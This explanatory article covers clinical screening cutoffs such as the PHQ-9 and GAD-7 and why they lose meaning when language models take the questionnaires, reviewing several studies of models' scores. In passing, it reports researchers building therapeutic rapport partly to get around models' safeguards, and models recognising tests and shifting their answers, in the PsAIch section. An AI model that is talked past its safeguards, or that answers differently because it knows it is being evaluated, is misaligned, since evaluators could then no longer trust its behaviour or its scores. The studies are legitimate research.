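# Why clinical cutoff scores lose their meaning when the test-taker is a language model

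## What a clinical cutoff score means for a person

Clinicians use short questionnaires to screen people for undiagnosed mental disorders. The person rates how often each of several symptoms has been a problem, and the clinician adds up the ratings. Anyone whose total reaches a fixed number, the clinical cutoff, goes on to a fuller assessment. Researchers have recently given the same questionnaires to language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, and some models have scored above the cutoffs. Judging those scores requires knowing what they would mean if a person got them. For people, a cutoff's meaning comes from a comparison with either diagnoses or an average, and these two comparisons are easy to confuse.

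### The PHQ-9 and the GAD-7

The PHQ-9 (Patient Health Questionnaire-9) covers depression with nine items, which correspond to the nine symptoms in the American Psychiatric Association's criteria for major depression, including low mood, loss of interest, poor sleep, changes in appetite and thoughts of self-harm. The GAD-7 (Generalized Anxiety Disorder 7-item scale) covers anxiety with seven items, such as feeling nervous, being unable to stop worrying and having trouble relaxing. On both, respondents report how often they experienced each problem over the past two weeks by choosing "not at all" (0 points), "several days" (1), "more than half the days" (2) or "nearly every day" (3). Total scores therefore range from 0 to 27 on the PHQ-9 and from 0 to 21 on the GAD-7.

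Each total falls into a severity band. The PHQ-9 bands below are from *A Cross-Sectional Study on the Prevalence of Depressive Symptoms*, a survey in Peru during the Covid-19 pandemic. The GAD-7 bands are from *Psychometric evaluation and community norms of the GAD-7* (Kliem, Sachser and colleagues, 2025), which applied them to a sample of the German population.

| Band | PHQ-9 total | GAD-7 total |
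|---|---|---|
| Minimal | 0–4 | 0–4 |
| Mild | 5–9 | 5–9 |
| Moderate | 10–14 | 10–14 |
| Moderately severe | 15–19 | (no such band) |
| Severe | 20–27 | 15–21 |

On both questionnaires the usual screening cutoff is 10, the bottom of the "moderate" band.

A cutoff applies only to the total score. Someone who answers "several days" to all nine PHQ-9 items scores 9 and screens negative; with one answer a single step higher, the same person scores 10 and screens positive. Another person reaches 10 by having three symptoms nearly every day, a fourth on several days and none of the others. A clinician would want to distinguish these two people, but their totals are the same. Answering habits also affect the total. A person who leans one step towards "nearly every day" on every item adds nine points to their PHQ-9 total and seven to their GAD-7 total, which can move them up more than one severity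 band.

### Checking a cutoff against diagnoses

The cutoff of 10 is based on studies in which the same people fill in the questionnaire and sit a diagnostic interview at about the same time. Researchers treat the interview result as the correct diagnosis, called the reference diagnosis, and count how often the questionnaire agrees with it. Sensitivity is the share of people with the disorder who score at or above the cutoff. Specificity is the share of people without the disorder who score below it. Raising the cutoff reduces false alarms but misses more cases.

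The GAD-7 cutoff of 10 comes from a study by Spitzer, Kroenke, Williams and Löwe (2006). They recruited 2,740 adult patients at 15 primary care clinics in the United States, and mental health professionals interviewed 965 of them by telephone within a week of the questionnaire. The team chose 10 because it struck a good balance between missed cases and false positives, with a sensitivity of 89% and a specificity of 82% for generalised anxiety disorder. Kliem and colleagues still cite these figures.

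Later evidence is less favourable. Aktürk, Hapfelmeier and colleagues (2025) combined 35 studies of the GAD-7, with 15,274 participants, in *Generalized anxiety disorder 7-item (GAD-7) and 2-item (GAD-2) scales*, a review for Cochrane, an organisation that pools medical studies by fixed methods. At a cutoff of 10, or the nearest one available, sensitivity was 64% and specificity was 91%. On these figures, the questionnaire misses more than a third of the people who have the disorder. For detecting any anxiety disorder, sensitivity fell to 48%. Results also varied widely, with sensitivity in single studies ranging from 9% to 91%. Many of the studies had methodological weaknesses, and their participants ranged from students and migrant workers to people with epilepsy or cancer, so Aktürk and colleagues call their estimates "rough averages".

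Negeri, Levis and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy of the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 for screening to detect major depression*, did the same for the PHQ-9 on a larger scale. They obtained the individual records of 44,503 participants in 100 studies, 4,541 of whom had major depression, and calculated accuracy at every cutoff from 5 to 15. They also separated the results by the type of interview the original researchers had used. In a semistructured interview, a trained clinician follows up answers and uses judgement, much as in an ordinary diagnosis, while in a fully structured interview a lay interviewer reads out a fixed script.

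| PHQ-9 cutoff | Semistructured interview: sensitivity / specificity | Fully structured interview: sensitivity / specificity |
|---|---|---|
| 5 or more | 98% / 53% | 91% / 61% |
| 8 or more | 92% / 74% | 77% / 81% |
| 10 or more | 85% / 85% | 64% / 88% |
| 15 or more | 52% / 96% | 32% / 97% |

The questionnaire is the same in both columns, but its sensitivity at the standard cutoff differs by 21 points. Negeri and colleagues attribute this to the scripted interviews, which lead to a depression diagnosis for many people whom a clinician would not diagnose. The PHQ-9 then appears to miss cases of depression that may not have existed. Sensitivity therefore measures agreement between two procedures, so it can be no better than the reference diagnosis and cannot be calculated without one.

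Even the cutoff of 10 is less firm than its wide use suggests. Researchers usually pick the cutoff with the highest Youden index, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1. In *Data-Driven Cutoff Selection for the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 Depression Screening Tool*, Levis, Bhandari and colleagues (2024) reanalyzed the same 100 studies and found that the best cutoff by this measure ranged from 3 in one study to 18 in another. To test whether differences between the populations explained this range, they pooled all the participants into a single population and drew 1,000 random samples of 100 people from it. The best cutoff still varied, from 2 to 21. With 1,000 people per sample, the range narrowed to between 5 and 11, which shows that much of the variation is due to chance.

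Choosing the cutoff and measuring its accuracy in the same sample also makes it look more accurate than it is. Levis and colleagues found that this inflated sensitivity by an average of 6.4 percentage points in the samples of 100 and 1.8 points in the samples of 1,000. Spitzer and his co-authors also chose their cutoff from their own data, but with 965 interviews the inflation was probably modest and can hardly account for the whole fall from 89% to 64%.

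The cutoff with the best statistical balance does not have to be the best one for a clinic, and Negeri and colleagues see no clinical reason to prefer it. Choosing a cutoff is partly a decision about which errors are worse. A service with few staff might choose a higher number to avoid unnecessary assessments, while one that fears missing a patient might choose a lower one.

### What a positive screen is worth

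Sensitivity starts from people whose diagnosis is known and gives the chance of a high score. Anyone holding a score needs the reverse: the chance that a person who scored high has the disorder. This is the positive predictive value, and it depends on a third quantity, the base rate, which is how common the disorder is in the group being tested:

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × base rate) / [sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate)]

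The numerator is the share of the whole group who have the disorder and score high. The denominator is that share plus the share who score high without having the disorder.

The chance that a person who screens positive has the disorder depends on how common it is in the group tested, even if the questions, the cutoff and the person's answers are the same. In the 2006 figures for the GAD-7, 89% of people with the disorder score 10 or more, as do 18% of people without it. In a group of 1,000 people with a base rate of 5%, about 45 of the 50 people with the disorder screen positive, as do 171 of the 950 without it. Only 21% of those who screen positive have the disorder. In a clinic of 1,000 people with a base rate of 30%, 267 of the 300 people with the disorder screen positive, as do 126 of the 700 without it, and 68% of those who screen positive have the disorder.

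| Base rate | Positives who have the disorder, on the 2006 figures | Positives who have the disorder, on the Cochrane figures |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 7% |
| 5% | 21% | 27% |
| 12% | 40% | 49% |
| 30% | 68% | 75% |

The Cochrane figures give somewhat better odds at each base rate because their higher specificity means fewer false alarms, which raises the predictive value. But they also imply more missed cases. At a base rate of 30%, they imply 108 missed cases per 1,000 people, compared with 33 for the 2006 figures.

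The PHQ-9's positive predictive value also depends on the base rate. For the standard cutoff, compared against semistructured interviews, Negeri and colleagues calculated a positive predictive value of 23% at a base rate of 5% and 65% at a base rate of 25%.

The low end of the table occurs in practice. *Assessing anxiety among adolescents in Hong Kong* compared the GAD-7 with a structured interview in a community sample where, judging from the published figures, only a little over 1% had generalised anxiety disorder. At a cutoff of 10, the sensitivity was 63% and the specificity 88%, both respectable compared with the pooled studies, but only 7.1% of the adolescents who screened positive had the disorder. In a group where nobody has the disorder, every positive is false, however well the cutoff has performed elsewhere.

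Even in people, then, a positive screen is not a diagnosis. The GAD-7 instructions from the University of Washington (2017) recommend a cutoff of 10 for "further evaluation". Aktürk and colleagues state that the questionnaire alone can neither diagnose an anxiety disorder nor rule one out, and Levis and colleagues make the same point about diagnosing depression by questionnaire. Base rates are one reason. The other is that seven ratings of the past two weeks cannot establish all the criteria for generalised anxiety disorder: excessive anxiety on most days over six months, difficulty controlling the worry, and at least three of six further symptoms, such as fatigue or muscle tension.

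Researchers do not always keep to the distinction. *Sex differences in type of exercise associated with depression in South Korean adults*, for example, defines depression as a PHQ-9 score of 10 or more, citing the cutoff's 88% sensitivity and 88% specificity in the first PHQ-9 study. This shorthand may do little harm when comparing large groups, but applying it to one test-taker treats a reason for further assessment as a finding. The word "severe" can lead to the same mistake, since on these questionnaires it only names the top range of totals.

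### Cutoffs that measure distance from an average

Other clinical questionnaires draw their line without any reference diagnosis. The test's publisher gives it to a large reference group, usually a sample of the general population, and expresses each later score as a distance from that group's average. The commonest unit is the T-score:

T = 50 + 10 × (x − mean) / SD

Here x is the test-taker's raw score, and the mean and standard deviation (SD, a measure of how widely scores spread) come from the reference group. An average score gives a T of 50, and each standard deviation above the average adds 10.

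The best-known example is the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory (MMPI), a long true-or-false questionnaire about personality and mental disorder. Its users conventionally start the clinical range at a T-score of 65, which is one and a half standard deviations above the mean. *Psychological characteristics and associations between living kidney transplantation recipients and their donors* applies this rule to the 567-item version, the MMPI-2, treating scores between 50 and 65 as normal and scores of 65 or more as clinically significant. A shorter revision, the MMPI-2-RF, adjusts the formula for most of its scales so that a given T-score marks the same percentile on each. On those scales, a T-score of 65 is the 92nd percentile, according to *MMPI-2-RF Profiles in Child Custody Litigants*.

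It follows that about 8% of the reference group lies beyond the line on any one of those scales, by construction. The figure would be 8% in a population with no mental disorder and 8% in a population full of it. A T-score of 65 shows that a score is unusual for the reference group. Whether unusual scorers tend to be ill is a separate matter, which takes separate evidence. A long questionnaire with many scales also gives each person many chances to be unusual: if ten such scales were unrelated to one another, more than half of the reference group would cross the line on at least one of them. (Real scales overlap, so the true share is lower.)

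The choice of reference group can change the reading entirely. In the pooled PHQ-9 data, Levis and colleagues found that people without major depression averaged 4 points with a standard deviation of 4, and people with it averaged 13 with a standard deviation of 6. Against the first group, a score of 10 gives a T of 50 + 10 × (10 − 4)/4, which is 65. Against the second it gives 50 + 10 × (10 − 13)/6, which is 45. The same ten points are high for someone without depression and a little below average for someone with it. (That the first result lands exactly on the MMPI's line is a coincidence, helped by rounding.)

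The GAD-7 has norms of this kind too, alongside its screening cutoff. Kliem and colleagues based theirs on a survey of 2,519 residents of Germany aged 16 and over, carried out between December 2020 and March 2021. About 81% scored in the minimal range, about 4.3% scored 10 or more, and 1% reached the severe band. The share scoring 10 or more was 1.9% among those aged 25 to 34 and 6.3% among those aged 35 to 44. A cutoff at the 92nd percentile of the whole sample, following the MMPI's convention, would fall at a score of 7. That is no argument against the screening cutoff of 10, which serves a different purpose. Percentiles show how rare a score is among German residents, but finding out how many of the 4.3% had an anxiety disorder would require interviewing them.

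### How a language model answers

A person filling in the GAD-7 reports, more or less accurately, what they remember of the past two weeks. A language model produces its answers differently, and three facts about that process matter for interpreting its score.

A language model works on text in tokens, each a word or part of a word. It computes a probability for every possible next token, given the text so far. Software then draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The answer to a questionnaire item is therefore a sample. If a model gives "several days" a probability of 60% and "not at all" 40%, asking it many times will produce both answers, and the total score will vary from one run to the next. Users can often set the software to take the most probable token every time, which makes the answers far more repeatable but hides how probable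 the other answers were.

The model computes these probabilities from all the text in the session, which is one conversation from the first prompt to the last answer. That text includes any instructions the developer placed at the start, the earlier items, and the model's own answers to them. It also includes the frame, which is the role and tone set by the prompt, such as a therapist talking to a client. If a model has answered "nearly every day" to two items, it computes its answer to the third partly from those answers. Earlier questions influence people as well, but a person can also recall the past two weeks. A model starting a new session has what it learned in training and the text it receives, plus notes from past conversations if the product supplies them.

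A language model first learns to predict the next token across an enormous body of writing, which includes people's accounts of their own depression and anxiety and much material about these questionnaires. In later stages, developers train the model on example conversations and reward the kinds of answers they prefer, including how the model describes itself. One developer may train a model to deny having feelings, another may train it to express uncertainty about them, and a third may leave it free to take on whatever character the user proposes. Two models that learned from much the same writing can therefore answer an item about feeling down or hopeless quite differently.

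## Studies in which models scored above clinical cutoffs

The best-known high scores come from *When AI Takes the Couch* (2025). Khadangi, Marxen and colleagues at the University of Luxembourg treated three chatbots as psychotherapy clients and then gave them psychiatric questionnaires, a procedure they call PsAIch (Psychotherapy-inspired AI Characterisation). The paper first appeared in December 2025, and a much longer revision in July 2026 added an experiment that changes how the original scores can be interpreted.

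### The first PsAIch scores

The December version covered ChatGPT (GPT-5 generation), xAI's Grok 4 and Google's Gemini 3. Each ran in two or three modes, such as ChatGPT's "instant" mode, which answers at once, and "extended" mode, which reasons at length before answering.

In the first stage, the researchers told each model that it was the client and they were its therapist. They then asked questions from a list written for human therapists, covering early years, relationships, fears and self-criticism, and replied with reassurance such as "You can fully trust me as your therapist". Part of their aim was to build a rapport they could later use to get around the models' safeguards. They never suggested that training had been painful, but Gemini compared it to growing up with "strict parents", and Grok described running into "invisible walls".

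In the second stage, the model stayed in the client role and answered about twenty questionnaires on anxiety, depression, autism, obsessive-compulsive disorder and other conditions. The researchers asked it to answer "as honestly as you can about your own typical experience". They adapted some wording, changing "over the past week" to "over your recent interactions with users". They gave each questionnaire in two formats, one with a single item per prompt and one with all the items in a single prompt.

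The table below shows the results for the GAD-7 and two other questionnaires. The Penn State Worry Questionnaire has 16 statements about worrying, and its totals run from 16 to 80. The Dissociative Experiences Scale asks how often a person feels detached from themselves or their surroundings, or finds gaps in their memory. Its scores run from 0 to 100, and Khadangi and colleagues treat 30 or more as a sign of possible pathological dissociation. In each cell, the first number is the item-by-item score and the second is the whole-questionnaire score.

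| Model and mode | GAD-7 (0–21) | Worry (16–80) | Dissociation (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, extended | 12 / 0 | 80 / 16 | 23 / 0 |
| ChatGPT, standard | 7 / 0 | 47 / 16 | 7 / 0 |
| ChatGPT, instant | 0 / 0 | 17 / 21 | 0 / 0 |
| Grok, Expert | 7 / 0 | 27 / 16 | 0 / 32 |
| Grok, Fast | 7 / 7 | 51 / 46 | 0 / 18 |
| Gemini, Pro | 15 / 19 | 76 / 80 | 88 / 54 |
| Gemini, Fast | 7 / 16 | 49 / 76 | 12 / 39 |

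Only four of the fourteen GAD-7 scores reach the cutoff of 10, none of them from Grok, and five are zero. When the researchers put all the statements into one prompt, ChatGPT's worry score in extended mode fell from the highest possible to the lowest possible, while Gemini's anxiety and worry scores rose. On the Geriatric Depression Scale, Gemini scored 24 out of 30 in Pro mode and 4 in Fast mode, regardless of the prompt format.

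Khadangi and colleagues attributed the drop in ChatGPT's and Grok's scores to the models recognising the tests. When shown a whole questionnaire, these models often named it and then gave answers that minimised symptoms. This does not explain Grok's dissociation scores, which rose from 0 to 32 and from 0 to 18. Some of these differences could also be chance variation between runs, because each number in the table is a single score.

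The severity labels are even less reliable. The paper's text uses the standard GAD-7 bands, in which "severe" starts at 15, but the notes to its results table start it at 16. Gemini Pro's item-by-item score of 15 is therefore severe by one definition and moderate by the other. The paper also describes ChatGPT's GAD-7 scores as "rarely zero", but four of the six scores in its results table are zero.

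Claude, made by Anthropic, has no row in the table because it declined the client role. It repeatedly turned the conversation back to the researchers' wellbeing and would not answer the questionnaires as if describing an inner life. Its missing score should not be counted as a low score.

In December, the researchers' main claim about the scores was that all three models "meet or exceed thresholds for overlapping syndromes". They added that readers should treat human cutoffs as "an interpretive metaphor, not a literal diagnosis", and they did not claim that the models were conscious. But they also described Gemini as "severely dissociative and maximally ashamed" and coined the term "synthetic psychopathology" for their findings. The press picked up the extreme scores. In *AI models score off the charts on psychiatric tests*, the technology news site The Decoder compared Gemini's dissociation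 score of 88 with the human threshold of 30, and its autism score of 38 with a threshold of 32. The article also covered the effect of the format, but it did not mention that Gemini's Fast mode had scored 12 for dissociation on the same items in the same format.

### One questionnaire under four frames

For the July 2026 revision, Khadangi and colleagues ran 100 new sessions to find out how much the therapist's manner mattered. They tested ChatGPT Instant and Thinking, Grok Expert and Fast, and Gemini Flash. Every session began in a fresh conversation with memory switched off. The model answered thirteen open questions, such as "What do you fear about the future?", and did two unrelated tasks. It then took the GAD-7 one item at a time, with the standard answer options and two-week period.

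The questions were the same in all 100 sessions, but the frame differed:

- **Warm.** The model was the client, and the therapist promised to help it feel "safe, supported, and heard".
- **Cognitive therapy.** The model was again the client. After each answer, the therapist asked it to pick out a sweeping negative belief and restate its answer in a more balanced way.
- **Neutral.** The model was the respondent in a structured interview and had to avoid the language of emotional reassurance.
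- **Boundary-setting.** The researchers told the model to say so clearly if it would be misleading to present itself as having feelings or symptoms. In that case, it was to describe its design and typical behaviour instead.

Each frame had 25 sessions, five for each product version.

| Frame | Mean GAD-7 score | Sessions scoring 10 or more | Sessions in the severe band |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warm | 13.1 | 80% | 32% |
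| Cognitive therapy | 14.0 | 96% | 40% |
| Neutral | 0.04 | 0% | 0% |
| Boundary-setting | 0.00 | 0% | 0% |

A mean of 0.04 over 25 sessions amounts to a single point across 175 answers. In one boundary-setting session, the model declined all seven items, and the data file recorded the refusal as a score of zero. The researchers removed that session, so the boundary-setting mean covers the other 24. The warm and boundary-setting means are 4.7 standard deviations apart, and psychologists conventionally call a difference of 0.8 standard deviations large.

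Khadangi and colleagues attribute much of this to warmth, but their design cannot separate warmth from the client role because the neutral frame removed both at once. The cognitive-therapy prompt did not promise safety or trust, yet it produced the highest mean. Both high-scoring frames made the model a therapy client without inviting it to object. The cognitive-therapy prompt also stated that the therapist would ask for "less catastrophic" restatements, which implies that the client's first answers will be catastrophic.

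The zeros are no better evidence of the models' true scores than the high scores are, because both partly reflect instruction-following. The boundary-setting prompt invited the model to deny having symptoms and told it to avoid diagnostic language, while the therapy prompts told it to be a client. In the two therapy frames, scores rose on all seven items, which a general tendency to choose higher answers would also produce.

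The experiment also undercuts the December explanation of low scores. After the last item, the researchers asked the model whether it had recognised the test. In all 100 sessions it named the GAD-7 correctly, including the sessions with severe scores. Recognising the questionnaire is therefore not enough to bring the score down. (The researchers asked only afterwards, so the result shows that the models could identify the test, and leaves open whether this affected their answers.)

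The same products answering the same seven items received the severity label "minimal" in every neutral session and "moderate" or "severe" in most warm ones. The statement "ChatGPT has moderate anxiety" is therefore incomplete unless it names the frame. Averaging over frames does not fix this. The mean of all 99 scored sessions is about 7, which is in the "mild" band, yet at most six of those sessions could have been mild, and the rest were either minimal or at least moderate. A different mix of frames would also have given a different average.

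The frame effect is large and repeatable, so the scores carry information about how a model responds to a given kind of conversation. Khadangi and colleagues conclude from this that a developer who tests a model only with neutral prompts may miss what it will write to a user who has spent an hour confiding in it.

Earlier text in a session can change a model's anxiety score. In 2025, Ben-Zion and colleagues reported that GPT-4, now several generations old, scored higher on a questionnaire about present anxiety after they gave it accounts of traumatic events. Relaxation exercises partly reversed the increase.

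The revision is more careful than the first version about applying human score bands to models. Khadangi and colleagues now write that the bands "carry no diagnostic meaning for the models" and that the GAD-7 has "no validated clinical interpretation for a language model". They still use the term "synthetic psychopathology", but as an "operational label" for distress-like self-descriptions that researchers can produce and alter with prompts. They also changed their description of Gemini's autism score from "clearly above threshold" in December to a score in the elevated range of a human screening test "under the tested client frame" in July.

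### The case for a stable pattern

Khadangi and colleagues argue that the models have a stable tendency to describe themselves in terms of their training, evaluation, constraints, and a worth that depends on being useful. In their view, the frame only determines how emotional the description sounds, so the models were not merely playing a part. To test this, they counted how often eleven themes appeared in the models' open answers across 525 sessions, including the 100 described above. The themes included training, shame or punishment, fear of replacement, pressure from evaluation, and limits or constraints.

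They compared their account with two rivals. The first is role play, in which the model writes what a therapy client would be expected to write. The second is self-conditioning, in which the model's early answers push its later ones further in the same direction. Their main findings were:

- When they put each question in a new conversation, the answers kept 96% of the themes found in continuous conversations. The first answers contained the same number of themes in both conditions. In continuous conversations the themes then became more frequent from question to question, so self-conditioning did play some part.
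- When they interrupted a session with an "authoritative" summary stating that the client felt no shame or fear and did not see evaluation as punishment, the themes did not become less frequent. The researchers concede that the summary may have kept these ideas alive by mentioning them.
- When they banned all vocabulary about training, explicit mentions fell from 17.1% of answers to 1.1%, but shame or punishment still appeared in 44.0%, compared with 42.3% without the ban.
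- When they replaced the therapy session with a workplace-style performance review, the themes remained, and Grok's answers contained more of them.

The themes are clearly robust, but it is less clear what this means. Some of them are simply facts about the models, so a model that accurately writes that developers trained it and restricted what it may do has already touched on two of the eleven. When the researchers told models to write about themselves in the third person and without emotion, shame disappeared entirely and limits or constraints appeared in 99% of answers. The total number of themes hardly changed, which makes it a poor measure of distress.

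The questions themselves also prompt the themes. The question that drew the most themes, about 4.5 per answer, was "How do you relate to the people who evaluate or rely on you?", which would be expected to produce answers about evaluation. The researchers also asked it in the fresh conversations, which removed the influence of earlier answers but not of the question itself.

The experiments do not rule out role play either. In their summary of ten tests, Khadangi and colleagues rate nine as consistent with their own account. They rate none as inconsistent with role play, with three consistent and the other seven mixed.

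Even if the researchers are right about the stable pattern, it does not support the severity labels. They gave the GAD-7 only in the four-frame experiment, so they have no evidence on whether a high score would persist in a new conversation, after a correction or under a ban on certain words. In that experiment, switching from the warm frame to the neutral one reduced the average theme count by about a quarter, from 50.6 to 38.4 per session, while the mean GAD-7 score fell from 13.1 to almost zero.

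### Twenty-two models answering in Russian

Fedorinina, Fattakhova and colleagues tested a broader range of models than PsAIch, which covered a few products in depth. In *Is your LLM an Agressive Narcissist with Depression?* (November 2026), they gave 11 questionnaires in Russian to 22 models, including several from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek and two Russian ones, GigaChat and Alice AI. Five of the questionnaires, including the GAD-7 and the Beck inventories for depression and anxiety, measure symptoms. The others cover personality, aggression and attachment to other people.

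There was no therapy stage. The prompt began "You are a human taking a psychological questionnaire" and asked for the first answer that came to mind. The researchers chose this wording because it produced the fewest refusals and the most usable answers. That makes sense for collecting data, but it removes the kind of response Claude gave in the PsAIch study. It also means the models were answering as an unspecified human, not about themselves.

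The study by Fedorinina and colleagues cannot show whether any model scored above a clinical cutoff for depression, despite its title, because they rescaled all the scores to run from 0 to 100 and did not sort them into clinical bands. Its main contribution is to measure how stable the scores are. They ran each questionnaire three times at each of several temperature settings (temperature controls how random the choice of each token is). Scores on the depression and anxiety scales varied most between runs, while two long personality questionnaires gave nearly the same results every time.

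Fedorinina and colleagues point out that people's symptoms also fluctuate more than their personalities. The resemblance may be superficial, because people's symptoms change as weeks pass and things happen to them, whereas these models received the same prompt again with nothing in between. The researchers measured stability with the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean. A standard deviation of 1 point gives a coefficient of 10% when the mean is 10 and 100% when the mean is 1, so symptom scales on which models score low will tend to look unstable. The researchers acknowledge this problem but note that some scales with higher means, including the Beck depression scale, also had coefficients above 200%, so low means do not fully explain the instability.

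Different questionnaires for the same condition did not always agree on which models scored highest. For anxiety, the correlations between questionnaires ranged from 0.44 to 0.76, and all were statistically significant. For depression, they ranged from 0.34 to 0.63 and only one pair reached significance, so a model that scores high on one depression questionnaire may not score high on another.

One of the personality questionnaires, the Eysenck Personality Inventory, includes a lie scale. It counts answers that are too virtuous to be likely, and a high count suggests that a person may be trying to make a good impression. Eighteen of the 22 models had raised scores on this scale. Fedorinina and colleagues attribute this to the later stages of training, in which developers reward safe and socially acceptable answers. In a person, a raised lie score would cast doubt on a low symptom score. But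 nearly all the models also scored high on neuroticism, a tendency to worry and be easily upset, which someone trying to impress would usually deny.

GigaChat had the highest depression scores, while a model that the researchers call GPT-6-Luna in most places and GPT-5.6-Luna in others gave answers indicating no symptoms of anxiety or depression. This result may not mean the model is healthy, because in the PsAIch sessions every product scored at or near zero under the neutral frame, including those that scored 10 or more under a warm one.

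After each questionnaire, the researchers asked the model to explain its answers. Many of the explanations described imagining an emotionally balanced person, avoiding extremes and keeping the answers consistent. Fedorinina and colleagues note that such explanations may not match how the model produced its answers, but if they are even roughly right, the scores describe an invented respondent.

Fifteen volunteers also completed the questionnaires and then gave them to the chatbot they used most, to test whether chatbots take on their users' profiles. Across all the scales together, people's scores correlated with their chatbots' scores at 0.63. This could happen without any adaptation to the user, since people and chatbots may both tend to score high on some scales and low on others. None of the five symptom questionnaires showed a significant correlation on its own. The study therefore offers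 no good evidence that an anxious user ends up with a chatbot that scores as anxious, although fifteen people are too few to rule it out.

### A psychiatric assessment without a cutoff

In April 2026, Anthropic included an outside psychiatrist's assessment of Claude Mythos Preview in the model's system card, the document in which a developer reports its tests of a new model. The psychiatrist spent about 20 hours with an early version of the model, in continuous conversations of four to six hours each. The psychiatrist took a psychodynamic approach, encouraging the model to voice whatever came up and looking for recurring conflicts. The assessment did not use questionnaire totals or cutoffs.

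The psychiatrist found that the model had a "relatively healthy neurotic organization", with exaggerated worry and compulsive compliance but no psychosis or severe personality disturbance. Its main emotional states were curiosity and anxiety. Its core concerns were aloneness, uncertainty about its identity, and a felt need to perform and earn its worth.

That last concern closely resembles a theme that Khadangi and colleagues found in ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini, which lends some support to their claim that it recurs across models. It also fits the simpler explanation that models trained on similar text describe themselves in similar ways. However, some PsAIch sessions scored in the severe band on a questionnaire, while a clinician who heard similar material from Claude judged it to be fairly healthy. The models and methods differed, so the two results don't directly contradict each other, but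 they show that such themes need not lead to a severe label. Claude refused in the PsAIch study, but the assessment also shows that not every Claude model refuses in every setting.

The psychiatrist also wrote a test for comparing models, with 400 emotionally charged prompts designed to provoke eight psychological defences, such as denial and rationalisation, and 75 control prompts. Another Claude model scored the responses and detected a defence in 2% of Mythos Preview's, compared with 15% for Claude Opus 4, 11% for Opus 4.1 and 4% for both Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. The test ranks Claude models against one another and uses no human threshold. Anthropic calls the assessments exploratory and says their implications for real-world behaviour are hard to predict.

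Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 (June 2026) lists no psychiatric assessment in its contents. Its welfare section draws on interviews, choices between tasks and measurements of the model's internal states. Mythos 5 came across as settled and content in these tests, but it repeatedly asked Anthropic to check its self-reports against evidence from inside the model.

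## Whether the evidence behind a cutoff covers a model

The GAD-7 scores in the four-frame experiment changed with the therapist's manner, which makes them hard to interpret. But even a score that stayed the same in every frame might not count as a positive screen, because the evidence behind the cutoff might not cover a model. Checking this takes no experiment. A screening cutoff requires independent diagnoses, a base rate, a test-taker from the population the researchers studied, and items that could be true of that test-taker.

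### Diagnoses and base rates

Setting a cutoff requires both test scores and diagnoses from the same people. For example, *Criterion-related validity and reliability of the Urdu version*, a study from Pakistan, reports the PHQ-9 totals of 1,731 pregnant women alongside the results of a diagnostic interview.

| PHQ-9 total | Depressed, by interview | Not depressed, by interview | All |
|---|---|---|---|
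| 10 or more | 430 | 142 | 572 |
| 9 or less | 24 | 1,135 | 1,159 |
| All | 454 | 1,277 | 1,731 |

The sensitivity is 95% (430/454) and the specificity is 89% (1,135/1,277). For a language model, only the last column can be filled in. In the four-frame experiment by Khadangi and colleagues, 44 of the 99 scored sessions reached the GAD-7 cutoff of 10 and 55 did not. There is no interview or other test to separate those 44 into correct results and false alarms.

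The cutoff's sensitivity for models is undefined, not just unknown, because no accepted procedure identifies models with an anxiety disorder, so there is no group in which to measure it. Giving the questionnaire to more models, or to the same model more often, does not change this. By contrast, if nobody has tested the PHQ-9 in a particular town, its sensitivity there is unknown, but researchers could use interviews to identify residents with depression and calculate what share of them score 10 or more.

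If we assume that no model has an anxiety disorder, all 99 sessions count as healthy and specificity is 56%. That figure depends on the mix of frames, because specificity is 100% in the neutral sessions and 20% in the warm ones. Sensitivity is still undefined, since there are no true cases to detect, and every positive screen is false by assumption.

A clinician's interview is unlikely to supply the missing diagnosis, although Anthropic's assessment of Claude Mythos Preview shows that a psychiatrist can interview a model at length. A diagnosis of generalised anxiety disorder covers six months of symptoms, and a model starting a new session has no such period to describe. A clinician can also check a person's account against other evidence, such as their appearance, medical history and attendance at work. A model's interview answers come from the same process as its questionnaire answers and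 depend on the prompt in the same way. Agreement between the two would show only that the model is consistent, which would also be true of a model playing a patient. Researchers could instead define a disorder-like condition by what models do and check scores against that, but this would produce a new cutoff for a new condition, and that cutoff might be far from 10.

The base rate is missing for the same reason. In the Pakistani sample, 26% of the women had depression, and 75% of those who screened positive had it. *PHQ-9 and PHQ-2 for Screening Depression in Chinese Rural Elderly* reports that 53% of those who screened positive at the same cutoff had depression, in a group where, judging from the published accuracy, only about 6% had it overall. There is no corresponding share of models to put into the formula. Using the human base rate would assume that models have the disorder as often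 as people do, when the score was supposed to help decide whether they have it at all.

### The reference population

Researchers often recheck a cutoff before using it in a new group of people. In the rural Chinese sample, a cutoff of 8 gave the best balance, with a sensitivity of 97% and a specificity of 89%, compared with 83% and 95% at the usual 10. Some of this difference may be chance, since the best cutoff varies a good deal even between samples from one population. Still, the researchers checked the cutoff even for people answering questions about their own sleep and mood, and a language model differs from the patients in the original studies far more than these people do.

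Norm-referenced scores have a similar problem. The T-score formula accepts any number, so a model's PHQ-9 total of 10 gives a T-score of 65 against people without depression. This shows where a person with that total would stand among those people. The model is not one of them, so the T-score does not show whether its total is unusual for a model.

### What a score of 10 requires without a body

Four of the nine PHQ-9 items, worth 12 of the 27 points, concern the body: sleep, energy, appetite and movement. A language model does not sleep or eat, so it could truthfully answer "not at all" to all four. It could then score points only on the items about interest, mood, self-worth, concentration and thoughts of self-harm.

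| Items on which the test-taker scores points | Highest possible total | Average answer needed to reach 10 |
|---|---|---|
| All nine | 27 | 1.1 |
| Five (no bodily items) | 15 | 2.0 |
| Four (no bodily items or self-harm) | 12 | 2.5 |

To reach the PHQ-9 cutoff of 10 without claiming bodily symptoms, a model must average 2, or "more than half the days", across the five remaining items, including the one about thoughts of being better off dead. A person can reach 10 on the four bodily items alone, so the same cutoff is much harder for a model to reach. The five non-bodily items add up to at most 15 points, so a model can reach the severe band, which starts at 20, only by claiming at least five points of bodily symptoms.

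The GAD-7 has less of this problem, because only its item about being too restless to sit still clearly requires a body. Without that item, reaching the cutoff of 10 takes an average of 1.7 points per item instead of 1.4.

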